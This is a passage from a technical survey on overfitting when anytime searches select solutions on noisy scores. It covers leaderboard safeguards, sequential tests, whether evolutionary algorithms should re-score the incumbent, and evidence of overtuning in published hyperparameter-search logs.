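They tested this version with a simulated attack like Zheng's on a leaderboard with 4,000 random labels. An ordinary leaderboard soon showed a large false improvement, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from the luckiest random guess. As with the records discussed earlier, the number of releases grows only like log k.

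They then replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a photo-rating competition on the contest website Kaggle. The final ranking hardly changed, with only a few swaps among the top ten. This competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, while the evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the simulation.

The version without a fixed margin can accept small edits that do not improve performance on new data. If an edit corrects two answers out of n and changes nothing else, the score rises by 2/n and the standard error of the difference is about √2/n, so the edit passes. Zheng exploits this by swapping two predictions at a time, which can raise the score step by step while the submission remains a random guess on new data. A fixed margin prevents this but also rejects small real improvements.

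Small held-out sets remain vulnerable to overfitting, even with the Ladder. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, attacked the Ladder in a simulated contest with about 40 held-out cases and 1,000 features, none of which predicted the outcome. They added one feature at a time and used the released score to see which ones helped. After ten rounds, the leaderboard wrongly showed that the model had removed about 60% of the squared prediction error. They suggest releasing an average over resampled versions of the held-out set, which makes it harder to see which features helped.

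An anytime search can use the Ladder's margin in place of greedy acceptance, but the proof applies only if the proposer, which generates candidates, receives nothing except the released scores. Many language-model searches also give the proposer the questions the incumbent got wrong. This reveals far more about the selection set than an occasional rounded score, so the counting argument no longer gives the same bound. Running several searches on the same items also weakens the protection. In Zheng's version of the bound, a contestant with M accounts needs M times as many items for the same precision.

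### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) analyses a more general method, the reusable holdout, developed by Cynthia Dwork and five colleagues. The analyst can use a training set freely but can access the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The algorithm compares each solution's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out score with added noise.

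Feldman (2015), one of the method's inventors, explains in *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* that the technique of adding noise comes from research on privacy. If the released answers barely depend on any single data point, an analyst can't tailor a solution to the particular points in the set. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the method raises the number of safe adaptive questions from the order of n to the order of n².

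Blum and Hardt note that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen solutions. The Ladder avoids this limit by scoring only solutions that clearly improve on the best so far. That is enough for a search that needs a score only for its best solution, while the reusable holdout suits an analyst who wants to know how good each solution is.

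### Betting on the items where two solutions differ

A stricter replacement rule can also use a statistical test to compare each candidate with the incumbent. In a conventional test, the number of items is fixed in advance. That number is larger than necessary for candidates that are obviously better and may be too small for the rest. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a sequential test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

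PACE runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same items and ignores every item that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining item, the candidate wins if it is right and loses if it is wrong. If the two are equally accurate, wins and losses are equally likely.

The test treats these items as a series of bets on the candidate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth each time, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the wealth does not grow on average, so large wealth is evidence that the candidate is better. The search replaces the incumbent when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable risk of a false replacement, and rejects the candidate if the items run out first.

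To see why this limits the risk, suppose the candidate is no better, and let P be the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α, at which point betting stops. The average final wealth is at most 1, and the cases that reach the threshold contribute at least P/α to this average, so P can't exceed α. Because of this result, known as Ville's inequality, checking the wealth after every item doesn't increase the risk.

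With α = 0.05, the wealth must reach 20. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and eight to 25.6, so a replacement takes at least eight wins. The candidate needs ten wins if it has one loss, 16 if it has five, and 25 if it has ten. A selection set of 16 items can rarely provide this much evidence, as Hu and Tang point out, because the two solutions usually agree on most items.

The fixed bet of half the wealth also makes small improvements hard to detect. If the candidate wins 60% of the items on which the two solutions differ, the wealth tends to shrink, because one loss cancels 1.7 wins. PACE then accepts the candidate less than half of the time, however many items are available. The break-even win rate is 63%, which corresponds to a true gain of 2.6 points if the solutions differ on 10% of all items. Betting a fifth of the wealth would make it grow at a 60% win rate, but reaching the threshold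 would take about 150 differing items.

Whether this tradeoff is reasonable depends on the proposals. The test worked well in experiments where ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among mostly useless edits. A more lenient rule may work better for a search that advances through many small improvements.

The guarantee covers one fixed candidate tested on items that had no influence on it. It doesn't cover a whole run, as ZayxShawn acknowledges. At α = 0.05, a search that tests 100 candidates no better than their incumbents will make up to five false replacements on average. One way to limit the risk of any false replacement to 5% for the whole run is to test each candidate at α = 0.0005, but a candidate would then need at least 19 straight wins to replace its incumbent.

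Hu and Tang add that picking the best of K candidates and then testing it on the same items also invalidates the guarantee. With four candidates, the risk of a false replacement can reach 20%. One remedy is their select-then-confirm rule, which chooses the best candidate on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.

Select-then-confirm is stricter than greedy acceptance even with one candidate. In the earlier example of an edit that lowers true quality by 4 points, requiring a gain on both halves reduces the acceptance rate from 16% to 6%. The rule also accepts fewer good edits, because each half gives a noisier result. An edit that truly adds 4 points passes 58% of the time instead of 84%.

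Reusing items between rounds undermines both rules. Suppose the proposer sees four questions that the incumbent got wrong and writes an edit that fixes those four but is otherwise no better. If PACE tests the edit on a set that includes them, the edit starts with four certain wins, which bring the wealth to 5.1. The risk of a false replacement can then be as high as 25% instead of 5%. With eight such questions, acceptance is certain if they come first.

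ZayxShawn argues that testing each decision separately keeps this under control in practice, but offers no proof. In their main study, Hu and Tang took the proposer's examples from a separate pool of questions, which prevents this direct leak. But the incumbent's luck still affects the comparison, so lock-in can keep out a truly better candidate, and a strict threshold makes replacement even harder.

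## Proofs and simulations on whether to re-score the incumbent

A search can weaken lock-in by scoring the incumbent again with fresh questions or random draws. Computer scientists have studied whether to re-score mainly in evolutionary algorithms, which make randomly altered copies of solutions and keep those that score well. In several of their proofs, re-scoring makes the search much worse.

### The usual case for re-scoring

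The simplest of these searches is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which holds one incumbent. At each step it makes one altered copy of the incumbent, the candidate, which replaces the incumbent if it scores at least as high. One version of the algorithm stores the incumbent's score until a candidate replaces it, while the other re-scores the incumbent at every comparison and discards the old score.

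In *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024) give the usual argument for re-scoring, that a new score can free a search stuck on an incumbent that scored well by luck.

The best evidence for re-scoring the incumbent comes from ant-colony optimization, a method that builds routes at random, favouring links used in good earlier routes. *Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Noise* (Dinot, Doerr and colleagues, 2023) recounts two proofs about shortest-path problems with random travel times. An algorithm that stored the score of its best route could not solve some of these problems in less than exponential time. With re-scoring, the same algorithm solved many of them efficiently.

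Re-scoring can also help a search escape a local optimum by sometimes making it accept a worse solution. Sudholt, in *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018), constructs a rugged problem on which noise helps in this way. He also points out that noise can never improve an algorithm that is already optimal for its problem, since the algorithm could simulate the noise itself.

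### A problem on which re-scoring fails

Antipov and Doerr (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, compared the two versions on a standard test problem called LeadingOnes. A solution is a string of n bits, and its true quality is the number of ones before the first zero. For example, 1110110 has a quality of 3. In the simplest case, each candidate is a copy of the incumbent with one random bit flipped. With probability q, scoring a solution returns the quality of a copy with one random bit flipped instead of the solution's own quality.

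With stored scores, the expected number of steps until the search finds the all-ones string and scores it correctly is at most

(1 + q)n²/(1 − q)² + 3q/(2(1 − q)).

This bound is of order n² for any fixed q below 1, the same order as without noise. If half of all scorings go wrong, the bound is about 6n², compared with n² for exact scores.

The proof tracks whether the incumbent's stored score is correct. For the score to become too high, the noise has to flip one particular bit, the zero that ends the candidate's run of ones. This happens with probability at most q/n per step. The stored score is then the true quality of a string only one flip away. The search generates that string and scores it correctly with probability at least (1 − q)/n per step, so the repair takes at most n/(1 − q) steps on average. A stored score that is too low is equally rare and no harder to repair. The average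 number of steps from one correctly scored incumbent to the next is therefore at most

1 + (2q/n) · n/(1 − q) = (1 + q)/(1 − q).

Each time the stored score is correct, the search has at least a (1 − q)/n chance of a real improvement in the next step, and it needs at most n improvements. Dividing n by this chance gives the main term of the bound.

Sudholt had already proved that, with re-scoring, the running time is of order n² multiplied by an exponential factor. The exponent is of order pn² or n, whichever is smaller, where p is the probability that a scoring goes wrong. Once p grows faster than log n/n², the running time grows faster than any power of n.

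Antipov and Doerr attribute the difference to a second kind of mistake. Re-scoring can give a good incumbent a bad score, and the search then easily accepts a worse candidate. This happens often near the optimum because most candidates there are worse.

A rough calculation shows where the 1/n² comes from. Suppose the incumbent has k leading ones. If the noise flips its i-th bit during re-scoring, its score drops to i − 1. A candidate that has lost its j-th bit scores j − 1, so the search accepts it whenever j is at least i. Adding up these cases gives an expected loss of about qk³/(6n²) leading ones per step. The expected gain is about 2/n, because the search has to flip the first zero, and each success adds about two leading ones. The loss and gain balance at k = (12n/q)^(1/3), which reaches n only if q is about 12/n² or less.

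Antipov and Doerr also ran both versions 128 times at each setting, for strings of 8 to 512 bits and up to 100n² steps. Mutation and noise could each flip several bits. With 512 bits and only about one wrong scoring in 512, the re-scoring version never found the optimum in 26 million steps. Its best solutions averaged 59% of the possible quality. The balance point in the rough calculation is 29%, but a search can climb well past that if it happens to avoid such errors for a while. The version with stored scores took about 0.86n² steps, the same as without noise.

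When the noise altered about 63% of scorings, the re-scoring version averaged less than 10% of the maximum possible quality at 512 bits. The version with stored scores found the optimum in all but one run, although the noise was stronger than the theorem for this kind of noise allows. In that run, the incumbent's score counted three zeros as ones. The search could repair this only through a rare combination of flips, and it needed 9.1 million steps, about 1.4 times the limit. Lock-in therefore occurs with stored scores, but on this problem it is rare and usually short.

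### Re-scoring with a stricter acceptance rule

Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013) had already proved the same contrast for an even simpler problem, OneMax, in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*. The quality of a string in OneMax is its number of ones, and the noise was the same one-bit noise. With stored scores, the expected running time is at most of order n² + n/(1 − q), so the search is efficient unless almost every score is wrong. With re-scoring, it is efficient only if q is at most of order log n/n.

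Storing scores fails when every score is wrong. The all-ones string, which is the optimum, then always scores n − 1, while a string with one zero sometimes scores n. If the search stores that score of n, it will never accept the optimum.

Qian and colleagues then combined re-scoring with a minimum gain. They proved that if a candidate has to score at least 1 point higher than the incumbent, the search tolerates wrong scorings at rates up to 1/(2e), or about 18%. A minimum of 2 points works at nearly all noise levels, but it fails without noise, because flipping the last zero in a string gains only 1 point and the search would reject the optimum. Their third rule always accepts gains of 2 points or more and accepts gains of 1 point with probability 1/(5n). Its running time is polynomial at every noise level, but the bound they prove, of order n⁸, is far too large to be useful.

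The stricter acceptance rules succeed when the incumbent is re-scored, so much of the harm comes from combining re-scoring with greedy acceptance. When the incumbent keeps its stored score, the inflation in that score already acts as a minimum gain that a new solution must achieve.

Testing several candidates per step also helps. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova prove that a search which re-scores its incumbent can solve OneMax in the usual time of order n log n, even if a constant share of scorings are wrong. The number of candidates per step only has to grow like log n. With that many, at least one is very probably an exact copy of the incumbent, so one unlucky score rarely loses a good solution. In the earlier example where more candidates sped up the decline, every candidate was worse than the incumbent, so none was a copy.

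### When averaging more scores makes things worse

The search can also average many new scores instead of using one. On OneMax, averaging three scores for each solution is enough even if every scoring goes wrong. Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) show in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* that LeadingOnes is harder. If the noise flips a random bit in every scoring, the running time is exponential with single scores, polynomial with averages of (4/15)n⁴ log n scores, and exponential again with averages of n⁵ or more.

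This happens because the noise is biased. For strings of ten bits, the optimum is the all-ones string, which has an average score of 4.5. A string with only the last bit wrong averages 4.6, because the noise sometimes corrects the error. When the averages are very precise, the search detects this difference and keeps the worse string. With fewer scores per solution, random error sometimes gives the optimum the higher average, so the search accepts it. Even the sample size that works is impractical, at about 120 million scores per solution for strings of 100 bits.

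### Noise without an upper limit

The proof for LeadingOnes relies on the inflated score being the true quality of a nearby solution. Normally distributed errors can inflate a score by any amount, so there may be no nearby solution that is truly as good as the stored score. Keeping that score then helps only if its protection against bad candidates outweighs the longer periods without progress.

*Local performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a noisy environment* (Arnold and Beyer, 2002) analyses re-scoring the incumbent in the (1+1) evolution strategy, which works with real numbers instead of bits. The strategy makes each candidate by adding a normally distributed random step to every coordinate of the incumbent. In the analysis, solutions closer to an unknown optimum are better, and the scores have normally distributed errors that shrink in proportion to the squared distance from that optimum.

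In suitably scaled units, with very many coordinates, a step of size t changes true quality by a normally distributed amount with mean −t²/2 and standard deviation t. Bigger steps therefore lower quality more on average but can also produce larger gains. The table applies their formulas to t = 2, where candidates are on average 2 worse than the incumbent.

| Error in each score | Gain per step, re-scored | Gain per step, stored | Inflation of stored score | Best inflation | Gain per step at best inflation |
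|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.147 | 0.148 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.149 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.081 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.087 |
| 2 | −0.174 | 0.010 | 6.3 | 4 | 0.020 |

When the error is small, re-scoring the incumbent and storing its score lead to about the same progress per step. When the error is large, the re-scoring search gets steadily worse, while the stored-score search still improves slowly, accepting only 0.8% of candidates compared with 28% for the re-scoring search. The stored-score search also needs one scoring per step instead of two.

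The best inflation is the square of the error, which equals the threshold that Hu and Tang's rule gives if the incumbent's and the candidate's scores have independent errors. Re-scoring with this threshold would achieve the gains in the last column but would take two scorings per step. For the same number of scorings, storing would still do better when the error is 1, and the two would do about equally well when it is 2.

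Arnold and Beyer found that if the incumbent keeps its stored score, that score is always inflated by more than is best for the search, which becomes too strict about accepting new solutions. They suggest re-scoring the incumbent occasionally rather than never or at every step. The problem is worse with very small steps, because the search is then in effect scoring copies of one solution and keeping the best score, which continues to rise slowly.

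Averaging several scores per candidate improves efficiency only if the noise is strong. With the best step size and a stored score for the incumbent, one score per candidate is most efficient up to an error of 1.44, three are most efficient at an error of 2, and ten at an error of 3.9.

Stored scores can also disrupt a search that adjusts its own step size. A common rule shrinks the steps if fewer than a fifth of candidates beat the incumbent, because smaller steps normally succeed more often. When the incumbent's stored score is inflated, smaller steps can make success even rarer, so the rule keeps shrinking them until the search stalls. In a run with 40 coordinates and an error of 0.8, Arnold and Beyer saw only two real improvements between steps 500 and 2,000. The rule worked reasonably well with an error of 0.4.

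A search can also reduce its dependence on one lucky score by keeping several solutions. In *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model*, Lengler and Ravi (2026) simulated a search that adds an altered copy of a randomly chosen member to its collection, then drops the solution with the lowest stored score. The changes lowered true quality by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Without noise, keeping one solution was best. When scores had an error of 2, small collections made progress several orders of magnitude more slowly than without noise, but larger ones closed most of the gap.

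The slowdown occurs because the incumbent's score is inflated. With an error of 1, accepted changes lower true quality on average until the inflation reaches 5. At that point, a candidate has to score 10 above the average candidate to be accepted. That is about 7 standard deviations, compared with 5 without noise. In a larger collection, a candidate only has to beat the worst stored score to survive. Lengler and Ravi proved results only for exact scores, and they leave open whether larger collections keep their advantage under noise in the long run.

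The evidence is also mixed for problems with several goals. Dinot and colleagues prove that a simple search for the best trade-offs between two goals tolerates much more noise when it keeps stored scores than when it re-scores solutions. But in simulations with continuous noise, *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) found that overestimates did more harm than underestimates. All the algorithms did better under noise that could not make a solution look far too good than under noise with the same standard deviation that could. Undervaluing the incumbent, the main danger in Antipov and Doerr's proof, need not be the main danger under other kinds of noise.

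### More runs for the incumbent in algorithm configuration

A search can average the incumbent's old and new scores instead of choosing between them. In the earlier example, an instruction with a true quality of 68 had a recorded score of 74, so it beat a candidate whose true quality and score were both 72. If the search scores the incumbent three more times on fresh questions and those scores average 68, the average of all four is 69.5, and the candidate wins.

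Algorithm configuration is the search for good parameter settings for a program, such as a scheduling solver. A setting's score is its average performance over many test problems and random seeds. One run gives little information about that average, and fully testing every setting would take too long.

FocusedILS, a variant of ParamILS (Hutter, Hoos, Leyton-Brown and Stützle, 2009), gives promising settings more runs. One setting beats another only if it has at least as many runs and performs at least as well on the runs they share. The winner then gets bonus runs, so a setting that was merely lucky tends to lose its lead. If there are finitely many settings, the search eventually finds the best one because it keeps returning to every setting and adding runs.

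SMAC (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2011) uses a statistical model to propose settings and compares each with the incumbent as follows.

1. The incumbent gets one more run, up to a maximum number.
2. The challenger runs on one of the problem-and-seed pairs that the incumbent has already run on.
3. If the challenger's average on the shared pairs is worse than the incumbent's, SMAC rejects it.
4. Otherwise the challenger gets two more runs, then four, then eight, with a comparison after each batch.
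5. The challenger becomes the incumbent only when it has matched all of the incumbent's runs without falling behind.

This procedure avoids replacing a carefully measured solution after a quick test. It also rejects most bad challengers after a few runs, but it rejects some good ones too. If the difference between two settings on a single run is normally distributed, and the challenger is better by half a standard deviation on average, it has a 31% chance of rejection after its first run.

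The program irace, which López-Ibáñez and colleagues described in 2016, instead races a group of settings against each other. It runs all of them on one test problem after another and drops those that perform worse according to a statistical test. In its elitist version, the best settings from the last race keep their results, and irace can't drop them until the competing settings have run on the same problems and at least one new one.

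Once the incumbent has used every available problem and seed, its average is fixed, so the user still needs a final held-out test.

### The incumbent in Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. The model assumes that similar solutions have similar quality, and it gives a posterior mean and standard deviation for every possible solution, tested or not. The search often tests the solution with the highest expected improvement next. If a solution has posterior mean a and standard deviation b, its expected improvement over a target T is

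(a − T) Φ(u) + b φ(u), where u = (a − T)/b.

When scores are exact, the target T is the best score so far. Noise inflates this target, and this can change which solution the search tests next. Suppose solution A has a posterior mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 1, while B has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 4.

| Target | Expected improvement of A | Expected improvement of B |
|---|---|---|
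| 70, the incumbent's posterior mean | 2.01 | 1.60 |
| 74, the best recorded score | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The search would test A if it used the posterior mean, and A is probably 2 points better than the incumbent. If it used the recorded score, it would test B instead, because only a very uncertain solution still has a fair chance of exceeding 74.

Choosing the incumbent by posterior mean also corrects its score using the scores of similar solutions. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and scoring error has a standard deviation of 4. Based on its own score alone, a solution that scores 10 points above average has a posterior mean 2 points above average. If nine similar solutions have average scores, and the true qualities of each pair among the ten have a correlation of 0.9, its posterior mean is only 0.9 points above average. Scores of similar solutions can therefore partly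 replace repeat measurements, but only if the assumed similarity is right.

*A benchmark of kriging-based infill criteria for noisy optimization* (Picheny, Wagner and Ginsbourger, 2013) compared ten rules that use noisy scores to choose what to test next. The choice of rule made a large difference, and the three most intuitive rules did poorly. One of the ten, expected quantile improvement, ranks solutions by a cautious quantile of the posterior instead of its mean, so a solution ranks highly only if it has a good estimate and enough evidence to support it.

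### Where to spend repeat measurements

Optimal computing budget allocation is a theory of how to divide a limited number of measurements among a fixed list of solutions so as to maximize the chance of picking the best. Chen, Lin, Yücesan and Chick published its best-known rule in 2000. Let e_i be the error of a single measurement of solution i, and d_i the distance between its mean and the best one. For solutions other than the best, the number of measurements n_i should be proportional to (e_i/d_i)². The best solution, b, should get

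n_b = e_b √(Σ n_i²/e_i²),

where the sum runs over all the others. The rule is approximate and works best with a large budget.

For example, suppose four solutions have estimated qualities of 74, 72, 70 and 66, with equal errors. The rule divides 1,000 measurements as follows.

| Estimated quality | Measurements |
|---|---|
| 74 | 440 |
| 72 | 426 |
| 70 | 107 |
| 66 | 27 |

The incumbent gets the most measurements because the search compares every other solution with it. The closest rival gets almost as many, while the weakest solution needs very few. This plan reduces the standard error of the difference between the top two by 24% compared with measuring each solution 250 times.

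The true distances are unknown, so the search measures every solution a few times, estimates the distances, uses part of the budget for more measurements and then updates its plan. A good solution with unlucky early scores may get too few further measurements to correct the estimate, so the first round shouldn't be too small.

The rule also doesn't determine how much of the budget to spend on new candidates. *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise* (2024) addresses a related trade-off in an evolution strategy that estimates during the run how many times to score each candidate, weighing the expected improvement from more reliable scores against the number of scorings they need. *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (2026) counts every repeat measurement against the same total as new candidates. A fair comparison between storing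 the incumbent's score and re-scoring it must do the same, because re-scoring at every comparison in the (1+1) algorithm halves the number of candidates that can be tried with the same number of scorings.

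## Recorded hyperparameter searches compared with test data

Researchers have published logs of many thousands of hyperparameter searches, along with test scores that the searches did not use. Together, these show how often true quality falls during a search in practice.

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training a model, such as the learning rate of a neural network. A search tries one combination of settings, or configuration, after another. It trains a model with each and keeps the configuration whose model scores best on validation data held out from training. This is an anytime search, and the validation data are its selection set. In random search, the simplest version, the choice of configurations doesn't depend on earlier scores.

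Holdout is the way to score a configuration that takes the least computation. It sets aside part of the data, often 20%, for validation and trains on the rest. Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts and trains five models, each on four parts, then scores each model on the remaining part. The average of the five scores covers every item once, but requires five times as many training runs.

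### Overtuning and meta-overfitting

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) is the largest study of these logs. It uses the term "meta-overfitting" for inflation. Overtuning is the true quality of the best incumbent so far minus that of the current one, or how much quality the user lost by not stopping at the best moment.

Relative overtuning divides this loss by the largest true gain that any incumbent had achieved over the first one. A value of 0.1 means that the search lost a tenth of that gain, and a value of 1 means that it lost all of it. Above 1, the final configuration is worse than the first.

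The first two rows of the table are an example from Schneider and colleagues, and the last two continue it. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Incumbent | Recorded score | True quality | Inflation | Overtuning | Relative overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 60 | 10 | 0 | – |
| Second | 80 | 65 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 82 | 63 | 19 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Fourth | 83 | 59 | 24 | 6 | 1.2 |

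The second incumbent's score is 15 points too high, but there is no overtuning because it is truly better than the first. Overtuning begins with the third incumbent, whose inflation rises by 4 points while its score rises by only 2. In general,

overtuning = rise in inflation − rise in recorded score,

with both rises measured from the incumbent with the highest true quality. If all incumbents have the same inflation, there is no overtuning, however large the inflation is.

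### Earlier evidence

In *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation Data*, Ng (1997) argued that the candidate with the best validation score is sometimes the wrong one to keep. Ng's algorithm estimates how many candidates a search can compare before true quality starts to fall, then picks one from a lower percentile of the scores. This can help only if the candidates with the highest scores tend to be worse than those with slightly lower scores. According to Schneider and colleagues, the method worked well on very noisy artificial data but was too cautious on less noisy data.

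In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) drew 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 items each and tuned a classifier on each one, using cross-validation as the score. On average, the score kept improving, but the classifier's true quality peaked after 30 to 40 tuning steps and then slowly declined.

They also compared two versions of a classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version had one setting for how quickly the similarity between two items falls with distance, while the flexible version had a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version had the better cross-validation score on 11 datasets, but the simple one had the higher test accuracy on 10. On the heart dataset, the simple version's test accuracy was 83.3% and the flexible version's was 77.2%. The flexible version is equivalent to the simple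 one when all its settings are equal, so if the scores had been exact, a thorough search could not have done worse with the flexible version.

### Seven collections of searches

Schneider and colleagues re-analysed seven published collections of recorded hyperparameter searches. For the overall figures, they used only searches that drew candidates at random or from a fixed grid that they could treat as a random search.

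| Collection | Datasets or tasks | Configurations per search | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | 4 | 62,208 | Almost none |
| LCBench | 35 | 2,000 | Minimal |
| PD1 | 18 | At least 1,300 | Minimal |
| Reshuffling | 10 | 500 | In over half of searches |
| WDTB | 45 | About 400 | Varies with algorithm and metric |
| TabRepo | 175 | 30 to about 200 | In over half of searches |
| TabZilla | 176 | About 29 | Varies with algorithm and metric |

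In 38.5% of searches, even the best incumbent improved on the first by less than 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Schneider and colleagues excluded these searches because relative overtuning is unstable when the possible gain is so small. Of the rest, about 60% had no overtuning, and about 70%, including those, lost less than a tenth of their progress. About 10% lost all of it, but more than 15% did in the reshuffling and TabRepo collections.

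The collections with the longest searches had the least overtuning, so a search can score tens of thousands of candidates without losing quality. The theory predicts this if configurations differ a lot in true quality and there is plenty of validation data, though the re-analysis did not measure reliability.

The 10% figure is hard to apply to searches in general because it covers only the searches that had something to gain. It amounts to about 6% of all searches, but it leaves out the other 38.5%, which include every search in which the first incumbent was the best. Some of those probably ended with a worse configuration than they started with.

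The pooled figures also depend on which collection contributed the most searches. TabZilla has ten data splits and four metrics for each of its 176 datasets, so it could supply about 7,000 searches per learning algorithm. The pooled figures therefore probably reflect mostly its short searches of about 29 configurations.

### What makes overtuning more likely

Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) created the reshuffling collection for a study described below. It is the best source for comparing causes because they varied the conditions systematically. They combined four learning algorithms, three metrics, three dataset sizes and four ways of scoring, and ran every combination ten times on each of ten datasets, for a total of 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each.

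Schneider and colleagues fitted two mixed models, which are regressions that allow for differences between datasets and between random seeds. One predicts the odds of any overtuning, and the other predicts the relative overtuning when it occurs. The table converts the models' coefficients into multipliers. For example, if half of the searches have overtuning, multiplying the odds by 0.62 reduces that share to 38%.

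| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning when present |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items instead of 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 items instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five holdout splits instead of one | × 0.77 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of holdout | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times instead of holdout | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| Neural network instead of Elastic Net | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
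| XGBoost instead of Elastic Net | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost instead of Elastic Net | × 5.0 | × 15 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |

More data and more thorough scoring both help, as expected from the smaller error in each score.

The odds of overtuning roughly double in the first half of the search and hardly change in the second. If scores are independent draws, a search finds on average only 0.7 new best scores between its 250th and 500th candidates, so there are few late replacements that could do harm.

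The learning algorithm makes the largest difference in the table. Elastic Net is a linear model with few settings, while XGBoost and CatBoost combine many decision trees. CatBoost's high figure is partly due to how the measure is defined. Schneider and colleagues also measured test regret, the true quality lost relative to the best of all configurations tried, including those that were never the incumbent. CatBoost's test regret was only 0.7 points higher than Elastic Net's, while the neural network's was 1.2 points higher. CatBoost may have less to gain from tuning, so a small loss would be a large share of the gain.

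The metrics also differ in how finely they measure. A 20% holdout set from 500 items has 100 items, so accuracy can take only 101 values and many candidates tie with the incumbent. ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, can take many more values. This probably explains why overtuning is more common with ROC AUC but smaller when it occurs. Log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most, had the smallest relative losses.

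### What the logs cannot show

Test scores also have random error. Overtuning is measured against the earlier incumbent with the highest test score, so that score is probably too high. Suppose a search has had seven equally good incumbents, and any two of them differ in correctness on 5% of 5,000 test items. True overtuning is zero, but measured overtuning averages 0.3 points and is zero only one time in seven. Some of the mild overtuning in the logs must therefore be noise in the test data, especially where the test sets are small.

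The inflation measured from the logs is too low. In the 14,400 searches, the researchers retrained each incumbent on all the training and validation data before testing it, and the retrained model is usually better than the one the search scored.

The mixed models also make the results look more certain than they are. They include many time points from each search but no term for the individual search, so closely related measurements count as almost separate evidence. They also assume that each factor has the same effect in all conditions. Schneider and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and warn that even negligible effects can be statistically significant in so much data. All ten datasets are tables with a yes-or-no outcome, so the multipliers may not carry over to other tasks.

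Logs are also incomplete records of the search. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that developers often manually try different ways of preparing the data, such as different methods for filling in missing values, and keep whichever gives the best result. Many don't realize that this is also tuning, so they don't report it or account for it when they evaluate the model.

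The pooled figures cover only searches that choose candidates without regard to earlier scores, so they can't show what happens when a search builds each candidate from its incumbent. This is the biggest gap in the evidence for anytime searches in general.

Low overtuning also does not mean that a search went well. Schneider and colleagues compare two searches. The first tries one configuration, which gets 65% right. The second tries ten and ends with one that gets 78% right, although an earlier incumbent would have got 80%. Only the second search has overtuning, but its result is 13 points better. A fair test of a remedy therefore has to compare the true quality of the final solutions.

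### Repeated cross-validation

Repeating five-fold cross-validation with five different splits was the most effective scoring method in the 14,400 searches, lowering test regret by an average of 0.7 points compared with a single holdout split. But it trains 25 models per configuration instead of one, and every search tried the same number of configurations. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a user with a fixed amount of computing time should score 20 configurations this way or 500 with holdout.

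### Reshuffled splits

Most searches score every configuration on the same split of the data. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler et al.) instead drew a new split for each configuration. This seems like a bad idea, because the configurations then share less of their error and luck has more effect on which one scores best.

Reshuffling the splits can help because similar configurations usually make similar errors. On a fixed split, all the configurations close to the best one may score badly by chance, and the search then settles in a worse region. With reshuffled splits, each of them has a separate chance of a good score. Nagler and colleagues describe this as hedging.

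For example, suppose 100 configurations form two groups of 50, with true accuracies of 80% and 78%, and each score has an error of 3 points. On a fixed split, all configurations in a group have the same error, and the two groups' errors are independent. With reshuffling, each configuration has an independent error.

| | Fixed split | Reshuffled splits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking from the better group | 68% | 85% |
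| Average true quality of the choice | 79.4 | 79.7 |
| Average inflation | 1.5 | 7.2 |

Reshuffling makes the recorded score much less accurate but improves the choice. The improvement depends on how many good configurations there are. If only five of the 100 belong to the better group, the other 95 have far more chances of a lucky score, and reshuffling reduces the chance of picking one of those five from 68% to about 20%.

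The theory of Nagler and colleagues describes the same trade-off. Reshuffling helps when many configurations are nearly as good as the best and their errors are not too strongly correlated. It hurts when the best configurations stand out clearly, or when the errors are so similar that a fixed split preserves the true ranking. Simulations with 10,000 repetitions per setting agreed with the theory.

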